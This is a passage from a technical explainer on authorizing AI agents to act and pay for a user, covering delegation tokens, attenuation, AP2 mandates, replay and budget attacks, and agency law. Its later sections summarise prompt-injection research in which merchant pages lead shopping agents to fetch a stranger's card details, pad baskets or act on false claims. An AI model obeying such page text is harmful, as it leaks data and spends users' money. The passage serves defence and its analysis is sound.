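The agency's server wrote and signed everything in that token. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed dividing the information among three tokens:

- a user ID token, of the kind that sign-in services already issue, which identifies Ana;
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, limitations and relationships to other systems;
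- a delegation token, which Ana signs herself, and which sets out what this agent may do for her and until when.

The delegation token contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash. A shop that trusts Ana's sign-in provider can check all three and confirm that they belong together. A thief could not attach Ana's delegation to a different agent, because the hash would not match. If the agent ID token includes the model version and the operator replaces the model, the agent would need a new token with a new hash, and Ana would have to approve the delegation again.

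South and colleagues want the agent ID token to include the agent's limitations because a service may otherwise treat the agent as more capable than it is. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The patient's file includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a diagnosis from the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had presented a token listing this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the file.

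They also distinguish two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping specifies what it may do ("book a refundable flight"), and resource scoping specifies which accounts, tools and data it may use. They recommend building on resource scoping, since ordinary software can enforce a list of resources even after someone has tricked the model. A language model could draft these rules from the user's plain-language instructions for the user to correct and approve. But resource limits alone are a poor fit for Ana's trip. The agency's ordering service sells both refundable and non-refundable tickets, so limiting the agent to that service does little to control which kind it buys.

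Later work has kept the user and agent separate. South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends tokens that identify both. Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider both when deciding on access. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the sign-in standard that South and colleagues built on, adds rules for chains of delegation. The service must validate every step, and no step may pass on more permission than the delegator had.

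This line of work has made less use of the token that Ana signs herself. In the sequence that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, Ana clicks to approve and the authorization server signs. She doesn't have to manage a key, but the shop has to rely on the server's statement that she agreed. Signatures from the user's side have returned mainly in payment mandates and in the Agent Identity Protocol described below.

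South and colleagues also considered using verifiable credentials for all of this. Ana would then depend less on a single sign-in provider and could reveal only the facts a shop needs. But OAuth and OpenID Connect already have well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, so they expected that combining these protocols with verifiable credentials would be most practical.

### Attenuation

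An agent that passes on authority should be able to narrow it but never widen it. This rule is attenuation, and sets give it an exact form. Let *A*₀ be the set of all actions that Ana permits, and let *Aᵢ* be the set that the agent at hop *i* may perform. The rule is that

*Aᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ *Aᵢ* for every hop *i*

and it follows that *Aₙ* ⊆ *A*₀, however long the chain is. Suppose *A*₀ contains every purchase of travel to Lisbon for up to €1,000, and *A*₁ contains refundable economy tickets for up to €400. If the flight sub-agent tries to give a helper a limit of €450, then a €430 ticket would be in *A*₂ but not in *A*₁, which breaks the rule.

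One way to guarantee the rule is to let agents do nothing except add conditions. If *C* is the set of actions that satisfy a new condition, the next agent receives

*Aᵢ*₊₁ = *Aᵢ* ∩ *C*

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets that form it, so nobody has to compare the new permissions with the old ones, as long as the service checks every condition and nobody can delete one.

In token exchange, by contrast, an authorization server issues a new token at every hop, and the airline at the end of the chain has to trust that each server involved applied the rule. Reece points out that a recipient often cannot verify this from the token. Every hop also needs a call to the server, which is awkward for a sub-agent that exists for two seconds.

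### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, solved this problem at Google with a tool called an HMAC, which is a hash that also requires a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute it. Suppose the agency issues a macaroon, as they named their credential, to Ana's agent. It combines a secret root key with an identifier, and then uses each result as the key for the next condition, or "caveat":

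*t*₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "flights only")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most €400")

The agency gives Ana's agent the identifier, the first caveat and *t*₁. The agent adds the second caveat on its own computer and passes the identifier, both caveats and *t*₂ to the flight sub-agent. The sub-agent can add a third caveat in the same way. To remove the €400 limit, it would need *t*₁, which it has never had and cannot work out from *t*₂. When the order arrives, the agency repeats the calculation from its root key and checks that the order meets every caveat. The security blog Hacking Distributed (2014) explains that a holder can easily add a caveat to such a credential but nobody can remove one.

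However, anyone who checks a macaroon this way needs the root key, and anyone with the root key can make new macaroons. This is fine while the agency checks its own macaroons. If the airline also had to check them, the agency would have to share the key, and the airline could then issue itself permission to charge Ana.

Biscuit, a newer token format that the Eclipse Foundation hosts, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block containing permissions and a new public key, and sends the matching private key along with the token. Ana's agent uses that private key to sign a second block, which contains its restrictions and another new public key. It then passes on the longer token with only the newest private key. A recipient needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain, so it cannot forge a token. According to the library's documentation,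 *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, a holder can add a block offline, but changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can extend it.

In both formats, the result is still a bearer token unless a condition ties it to a key that the holder must prove it has.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit does not specify how to find an agent's public key or where to put the token in a request. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines the Agent Identity Protocol, which adds both. It works over ordinary web requests, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Prakash cites a scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers. Tomašev and colleagues had already suggested macaroon-based tokens for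 delegation between agents, but they did not publish a protocol or software.

An AIP token for a chain of agents begins with an authority block, which the user's system signs. This block sets the permissions, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the authority on. Each agent that delegates then adds a signed block with the next agent's identifier, narrower permissions and a written purpose. In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent starts with access to every tool and a $5.00 budget. It gives a research agent search and browsing, with a $0.50 budget, and the research agent gives a temporary helper only search, with a $0.10 budget. The helper can add a last block reporting its result, but by default this result is only self-reported.

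The checks take very little time. Verifying a chain with five delegations took less than a millisecond, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran the software on a single laptop, so the figures exclude the time a shop would need to look up a stranger's key over the internet. But a lookup would have to be very slow to be significant compared with the nearly three seconds the language model takes.

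AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. Prakash tried six kinds of attack a hundred times each, but a deterministic check that works once will usually work a hundred times, so the repetitions add little evidence.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permissions | Rejected | Rejected |
| Using an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
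| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than the limit | Rejected | Accepted |
| Leaving the purpose blank | Rejected | Accepted |

The last two attacks break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens don't have, so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. The rule about purposes is also weak, since a dishonest agent can write "flight search" and do something else. Prakash has not yet compared AIP with a real OAuth system and lists this as a next step.

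In a separate test, more relevant to AIP's purpose, Prakash made 100 attempts to widen a delegation by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time, and the software refused them all. This is good evidence that AIP enforces attenuation. The test did not cover an agent that misuses the permissions it has or a thief who replays a token before it expires, and Prakash acknowledges that the token alone stops neither.

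### Two valid tokens and one budget

Attenuation also fails to protect a shared budget. Suppose Ana's agent has a limit of €1,000 and gives the flight sub-agent and the hotel sub-agent a token for €1,000 each. Both tokens satisfy the subset rule, because each sub-agent may make only purchases that Ana's agent could have made. If the flight sub-agent buys a €1,000 ticket and the hotel sub-agent books a €1,000 suite, Ana has spent €2,000, even though every signature is valid and each purchase is within its limit.

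The rule compares each sub-agent with the agent above it, but never compares the sub-agents with each other. If *B* is the budget and *k* sub-agents each receive a limit of *B*, they can spend up to *k* × *B* between them. What Ana needs is a condition on the sum of everything they spend:

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₖ* ≤ *B*

A list of permitted purchases can't express this condition, because whether a €600 hotel is acceptable depends on what the flight cost. AIP isn't designed to express it either. Its budgets are ceilings written into each token, and Prakash leaves the surrounding software to track the total.

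One remedy is to split the €1,000 budget in advance, with €400 for the flight and €600 for the hotel, so that nobody has to communicate at the time of purchase. The other is a shared counter. Ana's bank or agent platform stores the amount left, *R*, approves a purchase at price *p* only if *p* ≤ *R*, and then subtracts *p* from *R*. In the table, each sub-agent makes one purchase and the flight comes first.

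| Flight and hotel | Two €1,000 tokens | Split of €400 and €600 | Shared counter of €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €380 + €590 = €970 | Both succeed | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| €380 + €615 = €995 | Both succeed | Hotel fails | Both succeed |
| €450 + €620 = €1,070 | Both succeed | Both fail | Hotel fails |
| €1,000 + €1,000 = €2,000 | Both succeed | Both fail | Hotel fails |

The split is too strict in the second row, where the flight left €20 unspent and the hotel was only €15 over its limit. Ana's agent could issue a new hotel token for €620, but it would first have to make sure the flight sub-agent could no longer spend the remaining €20.

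When a budget is split, someone must also track the spending on each part. Otherwise, a €400 token could buy a €380 seat at one agency and another at the next. If the token works at only one agency, that agency can keep the count. This restriction is easy to set for a flight that Ana's agent has already decided to buy from a particular seller, but harder for a hotel sub-agent that is still choosing among fifty hotels.

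The counter uses the money more efficiently, but Ana's agents can't buy anything when it is offline, and whoever runs it learns about everything they buy. It also has to reserve money as it checks, or two simultaneous orders could each be approved against the full €1,000. And it doesn't limit how much of the budget a single sub-agent can spend. In the last row, the flight sub-agent used up the whole budget on a ticket, whereas under the split, an attacker who took over that sub-agent could spend at most €400.

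Ana's agent can combine the two methods, with a counter for the €1,000 total and looser limits for the individual sub-agents of, say, €500 and €700. The €995 trip would then succeed, and no sub-agent could spend the full €1,000. For purchases, a bank is the natural place for the counter, since shops already ask it to approve card payments.

### Chains that cross between companies

The flight order passes from Ana's agent platform to the booking agency and then to the airline. Services within one company can all rely on the same authorization server, but these three companies may each use their own, and the airline may have no relationship with Ana's platform. Reece's draft, which sets out requirements for the IETF's working group on workload identity but proposes no solution, argues that no widely used mechanism fully handles this case.

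The airline would like to check the order using the token and information it has already stored. It should be able to confirm that every hop narrowed the authority, that whoever presents the token holds the right key, and that nobody replaced Ana's name with another. Reece wants the airline to do this without contacting Ana's platform during the purchase, because such a call takes time, fails when the platform is down, and lets the platform see where Ana is shopping.

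If the airline avoids the call, it may not learn that Ana has cancelled her agent's authority until it next updates its stored list of cancelled tokens, so Reece wants a limit on how old that list may be. A shared budget counter is harder to reconcile with the requirement to avoid the call, because it has to be checked at the moment of purchase. A split budget works offline, but otherwise the total has to come from a party that the airline contacts anyway, such as the bank.

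The airline also has to check Ana's rights separately from the agent's. Suppose the agency's agent may change bookings, and someone persuades it to change a stranger's flight while it is working for Ana. If the airline checks only the agent's permission, it will accept the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Giving the agent all of Ana's permissions instead would protect the stranger, but then anyone who took over the agent could do whatever Ana can. Reece proposes that the airline allow an action only if the agent has permission for it and the booking belongs to Ana.

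Two OAuth specifications solve parts of the problem. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers requests inside one company. When the order for the €380 seat reaches the agency, the agency's systems exchange the incoming access token for a new one that covers only this order. The new token lasts for minutes at most and contains details that must not change, such as the price. The fare, payment and ticketing services all check the same token. An attacker who gets into the fare service cannot use its copy to raise the price to €830 or start another purchase. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for work that passes between agents, in which each handover produces a new token but the original user and actor stay fixed. Neither specification helps the airline directly, because services outside the company must reject a transaction token.

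*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how authority passes from one company to another. The agency's agent asks the agency's authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the airline's server. The agent presents this statement to the airline's server, which checks the signature and issues an access token. The airline's ordering service therefore only has to handle tokens from its own server. Each server can also change the information it passes on, for instance by replacing the agency's customer number for Ana with the airline's, or by leaving out details that the airline doesn't need. By August 2026 the specification was in the queue for publication as an internet standard, well ahead of the other cross-company proposals in the process.

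This arrangement works only if the two companies already trust each other's servers, usually because they have exchanged keys. That is realistic for an airline and its regular agencies. The freedom to translate also means the airline relies on the agency's account of what Ana allowed. The agency's server is supposed to check that its request doesn't exceed what the original token permitted, but the airline cannot see the original. With an AIP token, the airline could see every hop, including the first signature from Ana's side.

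In a longer chain, the agent that makes the first request to another company may still have proof that Ana signed in, but the agent that passes the request on to a third company usually doesn't. The IETF draft *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026) defines evidence for those later steps. Fletcher and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, propose exchanging a transaction token for the statement that the next company needs, so that the details of the order can reach that company too.

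No token format removes the need to check who a new company is. The airline can download an unknown agency's public key in a moment, but someone still has to establish that the key belongs to a real travel business. Reece notes that the airline needs to do this only once for each company, since the company can sign any later key with its old one. The airline can also match its checks to the risk. It might accept a prepaid €380 order from the agency but ask for more proof before giving it forty seats on credit.

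## How an instruction becomes a mandate that others can check

Ana's request is in ordinary language, but a bank or booking agency can enforce only conditions that its software can evaluate as true or false. So somebody has to rewrite the request as a list of such conditions before anyone can sign or check her limits. In practice, her agent writes the first draft.

### What the translation loses

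Suppose Ana also asks for a hotel near the centre. One possible translation looks like this.

| Ana's words | A condition software can check | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "to Lisbon" | The destination code is LIS | Which dates and departure airports are acceptable |
| "refundable" | The airline returns at least 90% of the price up to 24 hours before departure | Whether a voucher counts, and how large a fee is too large |
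| "near the centre" | The hotel is within 1.5 km of Praça do Comércio | Which square is the centre, and whether a steep walk matters |
| "at most €1,000 in total" | Flight plus hotel costs no more than 100,000 cents | Whether the total includes luggage and the tourist tax she pays at the desk |

The conditions may allow purchases Ana doesn't want, such as a ticket in a cabin or on a date she never considered, or block purchases she would accept, such as a hotel 1.6 km from the square but next to a metro station. If *W* is the set of purchases Ana would accept and *M* is the set that satisfies the conditions, these errors are *M* \ *W* and *W* \ *M*. Stricter conditions shrink the first set and usually enlarge the second. Attenuation doesn't help, because it only keeps later agents inside *M*, which includes the purchases Ana doesn't want.

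Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts such conditions into mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do in a particular binding action. The first version, from 2025, had an "Intent Mandate" that could include criteria such as refundability and the agent's restatement of the request. Open Experiments' *AP2 Integration*, a third-party guide, gives a sample mandate for concert tickets. In the sample, refundability is a true-or-false field, but "close to stage" appears only in a text description, which ordinary code cannot evaluate.

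Version 0.2, from April 2026, drops the free text. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit an agent's purchases to listed merchants and listed item codes, but it has no limit for refundability or location. Ana's agent would have to search first, decide which fares are refundable and list their codes for her to approve. The booking agency could then confirm that a fare was on the list, but only the agent would have judged whether it was refundable. The list could also be out of date by morning.

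Developers can add a new kind of limit by specifying its name, its data format and how to evaluate it. Airlines could probably agree on a field for refunds, since they already have fare rules. A limit such as "near the centre" would need coordinates and a distance, which Ana would still have to choose.

### AP2 step by step

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method. The wallet or bank that supplies the payment details checks this one. Each type has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase.

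Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy the flight while she is asleep. The sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples* would run as follows.

1. Ana's agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows her both. She approves with, for example, a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
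3. While Ana sleeps, the agent finds the €380 seat. The booking agency signs a description of the basket.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. Ana's wallet checks the payment mandates, open and closed, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the agency. The agency checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets Ana's limits, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
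7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. It signs a payment receipt, and the agency signs a checkout receipt with the order number.

If Ana is awake, she approves the final basket on the trusted surface herself, and nobody needs the open mandates.

In step 2, AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key in Ana's place. The agency then relies on that company's statement that Ana agreed.

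Simplified, the open payment mandate for the flight might contain:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "agency-17", "name": "The booking agency" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
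  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": 1796473800
}
```

Even the unit of the maximum is easy to get wrong. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the field as a whole number of cents, but one of its own examples gives 100.50.

Hashes hold the documents together:

Hash(signed basket) = `checkout_hash` = `transaction_id`

Hash(open mandate) = `sd_hash`

Hash(closed mandate) = `reference`

The first hash appears in both closed mandates, under two names. If the agency raises the price to €410 after the agent has signed, the new basket has a different hash and the check fails. The same check stops a thief from attaching the payment mandate to another basket. The second hash, inside each closed mandate, links that mandate to the open mandate Ana approved. The third links each receipt to its closed mandate. In the example, the value beginning "A4wG4B" is a hash of the open checkout mandate and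 links Ana's two sets of limits.

This arrangement also gives Ana some privacy. Her wallet receives the amount and the payee, but only a hash of the basket. AP2 requires the agency's signature on the basket to include randomness, so that the wallet can't work out the contents by hashing guesses. The agent reveals only the limits that matter for a purchase, so an agency need not learn which of its rivals Ana had approved.

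AP2 fits a single purchase better than a trip. The agent cannot split one list of items across two checkouts, so Ana needs separate mandates for the flight and the hotel. AP2's total budget counts only spending under one payment mandate, so the simplest solution is still to divide the money into €400 and €600. The specification also does not define how one shopping agent hands a mandate to another, as Ana's agent does with its flight sub-agent.

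### What other payment schemes sign

The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2, which Google donated to it, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to develop specifications for agent payments. AP2 works inside a separate protocol for catalogues and checkouts, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's complete signed offer, so that the agent platform's signature also covers the shop's signature.

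The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, relies less on signed statements from the customer. In its original form, the customer confirms a purchase in the chat, and a payment provider issues a token that works at one shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. For Ana's flight, the token would keep the agency from charging more than the agreed sum. But the agency would have no signed statement from her showing that she had asked for a refundable seat.

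The signature in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly evidence about the agent, not about what the customer wanted. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it records what the customer authorised.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops are for agents, concludes that such schemes give strong evidence for the facts they sign but do not show that the basket matched the person's request. They also work only at shops that have adopted them.

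### Using one mandate twice

Reusing a genuine mandate can do harm. An agent that gets no answer from the booking agency may send its order again. An attacker may find a copy of a mandate in a debugging log. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied these risks at eBay, before version 0.2 came out. They distinguish replay in the same context, where one shop receives a mandate twice, from replay in a different context, where somebody redirects a mandate to another shop or task.

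Their remedy is a checkpoint between agents and shops. From each incoming request it computes

*context* = SHA-256(task, agent, shop, permitted action)

and compares the result with a value signed into the mandate. It also looks up the mandate's nonce and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together cannot both pass.

In a simulation with a mock shop, the checkpoint stopped all of the attacks, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none. The second result follows from the design, since that verifier could not recognise a replay, so the tests of each check on its own are more useful. Nonces alone stopped a mandate from being used twice in the same place but not from being used elsewhere, and the context check alone did the reverse. Together, the two checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, and the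 list of nonces needed at most about 12 megabytes. The list stays small because the system deletes each nonce after a short window, 60 seconds by default, by which time the mandate has expired. For an open mandate that lets an agent look for fares for two days, the system would have to keep the nonce for longer.

Version 0.2 has more protection against replay. The basket hash ties a closed mandate to one checkout, and the agent's key stops a thief from using an open mandate. An agent could still sign two closed mandates under one open mandate and buy two flights. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids this until the agent has a receipt rejecting the first attempt, but says only that wallets and payment processors "MAY" refuse the second. It also tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. Requiring the wallet to refuse would be safer, because the wallet doesn't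 have to rely on the agent's account of which mandates it has already signed.

Budgets have a similar weakness. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how approval systems tie a person's consent to an action, found that AP2's limits blocked every attempt in its tests to alter the terms of an approved payment. But a total budget worked only if the company using AP2 stored earlier payments and added them up. Otherwise, two payments each under the budget both passed, even though together they exceeded it.

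Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, propose that a bank check the mandate, check the remaining budget and book the payment in a single step. They tested this on constructed cases, such as a customer withdrawing a mandate between the first check and the payment. A system that relied on the first check released the payment in 23 of the 123 cases where the bank should have held it.

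### Valid signatures on purchases nobody wanted

Most of these problems have known solutions, but protecting the agent's decision about what to buy is much harder. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high in at least one of five ways of deploying it. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because they could find no complete public deployment. They conclude that valid signatures are not enough when an attacker has manipulated what the agent reads before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already shown prompt injection against the first version, though only on a single shopping task.

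*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tests three attacks on AP2's unmodified sample software, with a dishonest shop writing its own product descriptions.

| Attack | In the Lisbon trip | Success |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | A hotel's page tells the agent to fetch a stranger's card details "for compliance" | 90% of 50 trials |
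| An instruction to alter the basket | The agent adds an airport transfer nobody asked for | 56% of 50 trials |
| A false statement of fact | The page claims that the €90 room is closed and the €140 room has replaced it | 73.3% of 90 trials |

These rates are for small, cheap Gemini models, the kind that AP2's sample agents use by default. The researchers also improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, from initial rates of 32% and 14%, so the final rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve.

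The third attack is the most troubling because it uses a false statement and contains no instruction that a model could refuse. It worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on seventeen Google models, and larger models were not reliably safer. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 typically asked the shop about availability, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand. Google's consumer assistant rejected the false statement in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but acted on it in all twelve trials when the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence.

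Newer models can spend money much more safely. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a November test of agents that make payments, three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) each failed only one of 80 payment tasks. But while GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks that involved dishonest sellers, the related GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. An airline or bank that receives a valid mandate usually cannot tell which of these models is using it.

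#### Tying the basket to what the agent saw

Louck and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on the model. When the shop shows its products, the agent's software records each product's code, price and currency. The system later accepts a signed basket only if every line matches a recorded product and price, the quantity is no more than the customer asked for, the currency is one the shop displayed, and the lines add up to the total. The money must also go to the shop that displayed the product. In their tests, these checks rejected all seven kinds of corrupted basket and raised no false alarms. Ordinary code has to do the recording, because a deceived model could falsify the record.

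AP2's existing limits can block some attacks, but the sample agent for customers who are present leaves them empty. When Louck and colleagues applied a list of permitted payees and a price ceiling to other attacks that had succeeded, the list blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and the ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling blocked none of the 597 unwanted extras, because they didn't change the total, but comparing the basket with the recorded listing catches them.

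None of these checks stops the false claim about the €90 room, because the €140 room exists and the basket shows its real price. The comparison rejected none of the 68 baskets that the attack had influenced. Louck and colleagues therefore add a rule that requires the customer to confirm whenever they have set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. The rule flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which the customer wanted a more expensive product and had set no budget.

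They report that stating a budget removes the interruptions without reducing protection. This seems too optimistic. The rule no longer interrupts once a budget is set, so if Ana allows €600 for the hotel, a dishonest page can steer her agent from a €270 stay to a €420 one without triggering it. Her budget limits how much she can lose, but it doesn't show her that she has been misled.

What people see can also differ from what they sign. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that AP2's sample approval screen displays a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look identical to Ana.

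### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, which put a stranger's flight booking at risk in an earlier example, is named after a case that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a protected folder that also held billing records. A user gave the billing file's name as the output destination, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was the "confused deputy" because it used its own write permission on behalf of a user who lacked it.

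The attack on payment methods works the same way. The wallet let the agent choose which customer's account to look up, so a shop could get another customer's details by getting the agent to request them. Louck and colleagues apply the traditional fix, which is to stop the agent from naming the customer. The agent sends only its session number, and the wallet identifies the customer from the login, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent look up someone else.

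The fraudulent €580 hotel from earlier is harder to deal with, because Ana's agent can't do its job without the power to choose and pay for a hotel. Her mandate shows that the agent may spend up to €600 on a hotel in Lisbon, but not whether it chose this one for Ana's reasons or a fraudster's.

### Access control that considers the task and the source

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent defences, distinguishes between information that may influence a decision and a source that may authorise one. An agent may use a hotel's page to find out what a room costs, but the page should have no power to raise the €600 limit or approve sending Ana's passport to a new address. Because language models don't reliably separate instructions from information, other software has to keep track of the difference.

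One group of defences checks an agent's actions against its task. Conseca derives a policy from context that its designers have marked as trusted, such as Ana's own request, so it would allow a hotel booking but block an email to a stranger. DRIFT predicts which tools the agent will need and with what values, and can revise the plan as the agent works. This flexibility suits a search for flights, but an attacker can try to trigger any process for revising limits. Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang point out that an action can contribute to the task without being permitted. For example, booking a €900 suite would contribute to a trip to Lisbon even if the user had not authorised that price.

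Other defences look at where information came from. ToolFence checks the source of sensitive values, so it could require the hotel's account number to come from a payment directory instead of a web page. CaMeL uses one model to plan the task without ever reading untrusted text, and another to read that text without access to tools. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to make the same payment, the instruction probably came from the page.

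Louck and colleagues give costs for three of these systems, and Zhou and Zhang describe what the others depend on.

| Defence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Conseca | Someone must decide correctly which context to trust |
| Task Shield | About $1 per thousand requests |
| ToolFence | Someone must write accurate rules for each tool |
| CaMeL | Agents complete several percentage points fewer tasks |
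| MELON | Seconds of extra computing time on a graphics processor |

Louck and colleagues consider the extra model calls too slow or expensive for a payment gateway, which handles huge numbers of small transactions. For Ana's agent platform, though, a tenth of a cent per check is trivial next to a €380 flight, and a few seconds hardly matter in a search that takes hours. The drop in completed tasks is more serious, because people may switch off a defence that keeps their agent from finishing.

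The platform can also combine these methods with the mandate. Task rules can limit the agent to booking travel, source rules can fix where the payee's details come from, and the wallet can enforce the price. But the agent still has to choose between hotels using their own descriptions, and tracking the source of a claim doesn't establish whether it is true. If a page lists the €90 room as no longer available, the agent could try to reserve it on another site before paying €140.

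## When an agent's act legally binds the person or company behind it

If Ana's agent acts on the false claim about the €90 room and books the €140 one, the hotel receives an order with a valid signature and a price within her limit. A court deciding whether Ana has to pay could treat the agent like a human representative and ask what authority she gave it, or treat it as a tool and count whatever it does as her own act.

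### Authority, and the view that software is a tool

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the rules that US courts apply to representatives. Under these rules an agent is a person or a company, so the first example is a human travel clerk.

The clerk has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Ana wants, based on what she has said and done. Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that this includes steps necessary or incidental to her objectives. So if Ana asks him to book a refundable economy seat, he may give the airline her date of birth, but he may not buy a business seat.

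Apparent authority exists when the counterparty reasonably believes, because of something Ana said or did, that the clerk has authority. Suppose the clerk has booked her trips at the same agency for years, and Ana privately tells him to spend no more than €400 this time. A €450 booking would still bind her because the agency doesn't know about the limit, but the clerk would owe her compensation for disobeying.

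Ana can also approve an unauthorised booking afterwards, which is called ratification, either in words or through her behaviour, such as taking the flight. She has to know the important facts, and she can't keep the seat while rejecting the price.

If none of these applies, Ana owes nothing, and the agency can usually claim its loss from the clerk, who implicitly promised that he had authority. The agency could not claim its loss from an AI agent, which has no money and cannot be sued. It is also unclear what it would mean for software to "reasonably believe" something about Ana's wishes.

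The Restatement avoids both problems by excluding software. As Wu quotes it, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The official commentary adds that a user is responsible for a program's malfunction, as for any other instrument's, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it. On this view the €450 order is Ana's, just as if she had placed it herself through a browser.

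The tool view is easy to apply, protects sellers who cannot know what a customer told her software, and puts the risk on the person who chose to use the agent. But unlike ordinary tools, agents interpret instructions, and a stranger may be able to redirect them by writing a sentence on a web page. A court that found the tool view too harsh could borrow the test for apparent authority, which works well for software because it depends on what the seller could reasonably believe, not on what the agent believed.

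The law of agency applies directly, rather than by analogy, to some links in Ana's chain. The booking agency is a company, so it can be an agent in the full legal sense. If it orders a ticket from the airline without authority, the airline can bring a claim against the agency.

### Contracts made by software

Software can form a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that is law in every US state except New York, which has its own rules. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also make one. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms.

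Ana therefore can't get out of a booking by saying she was asleep, but the agency still has to show that the order was hers. Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the official commentary includes an act of their electronic agent. The agency may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked, so a verified signature is useful evidence.

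UETA also has a rule on errors, in section 10. Suppose Ana herself types 11 instead of 1 on an airline's automated website. She can cancel the effect of the mistake if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, and if she then

- promptly tells the airline about the error;
- takes reasonable steps to return what she received;
- has not used it or benefited from it.

An airline's terms cannot remove this protection, but it usually doesn't apply if the customer saw a confirmation page, because they then had a chance to correct the order.

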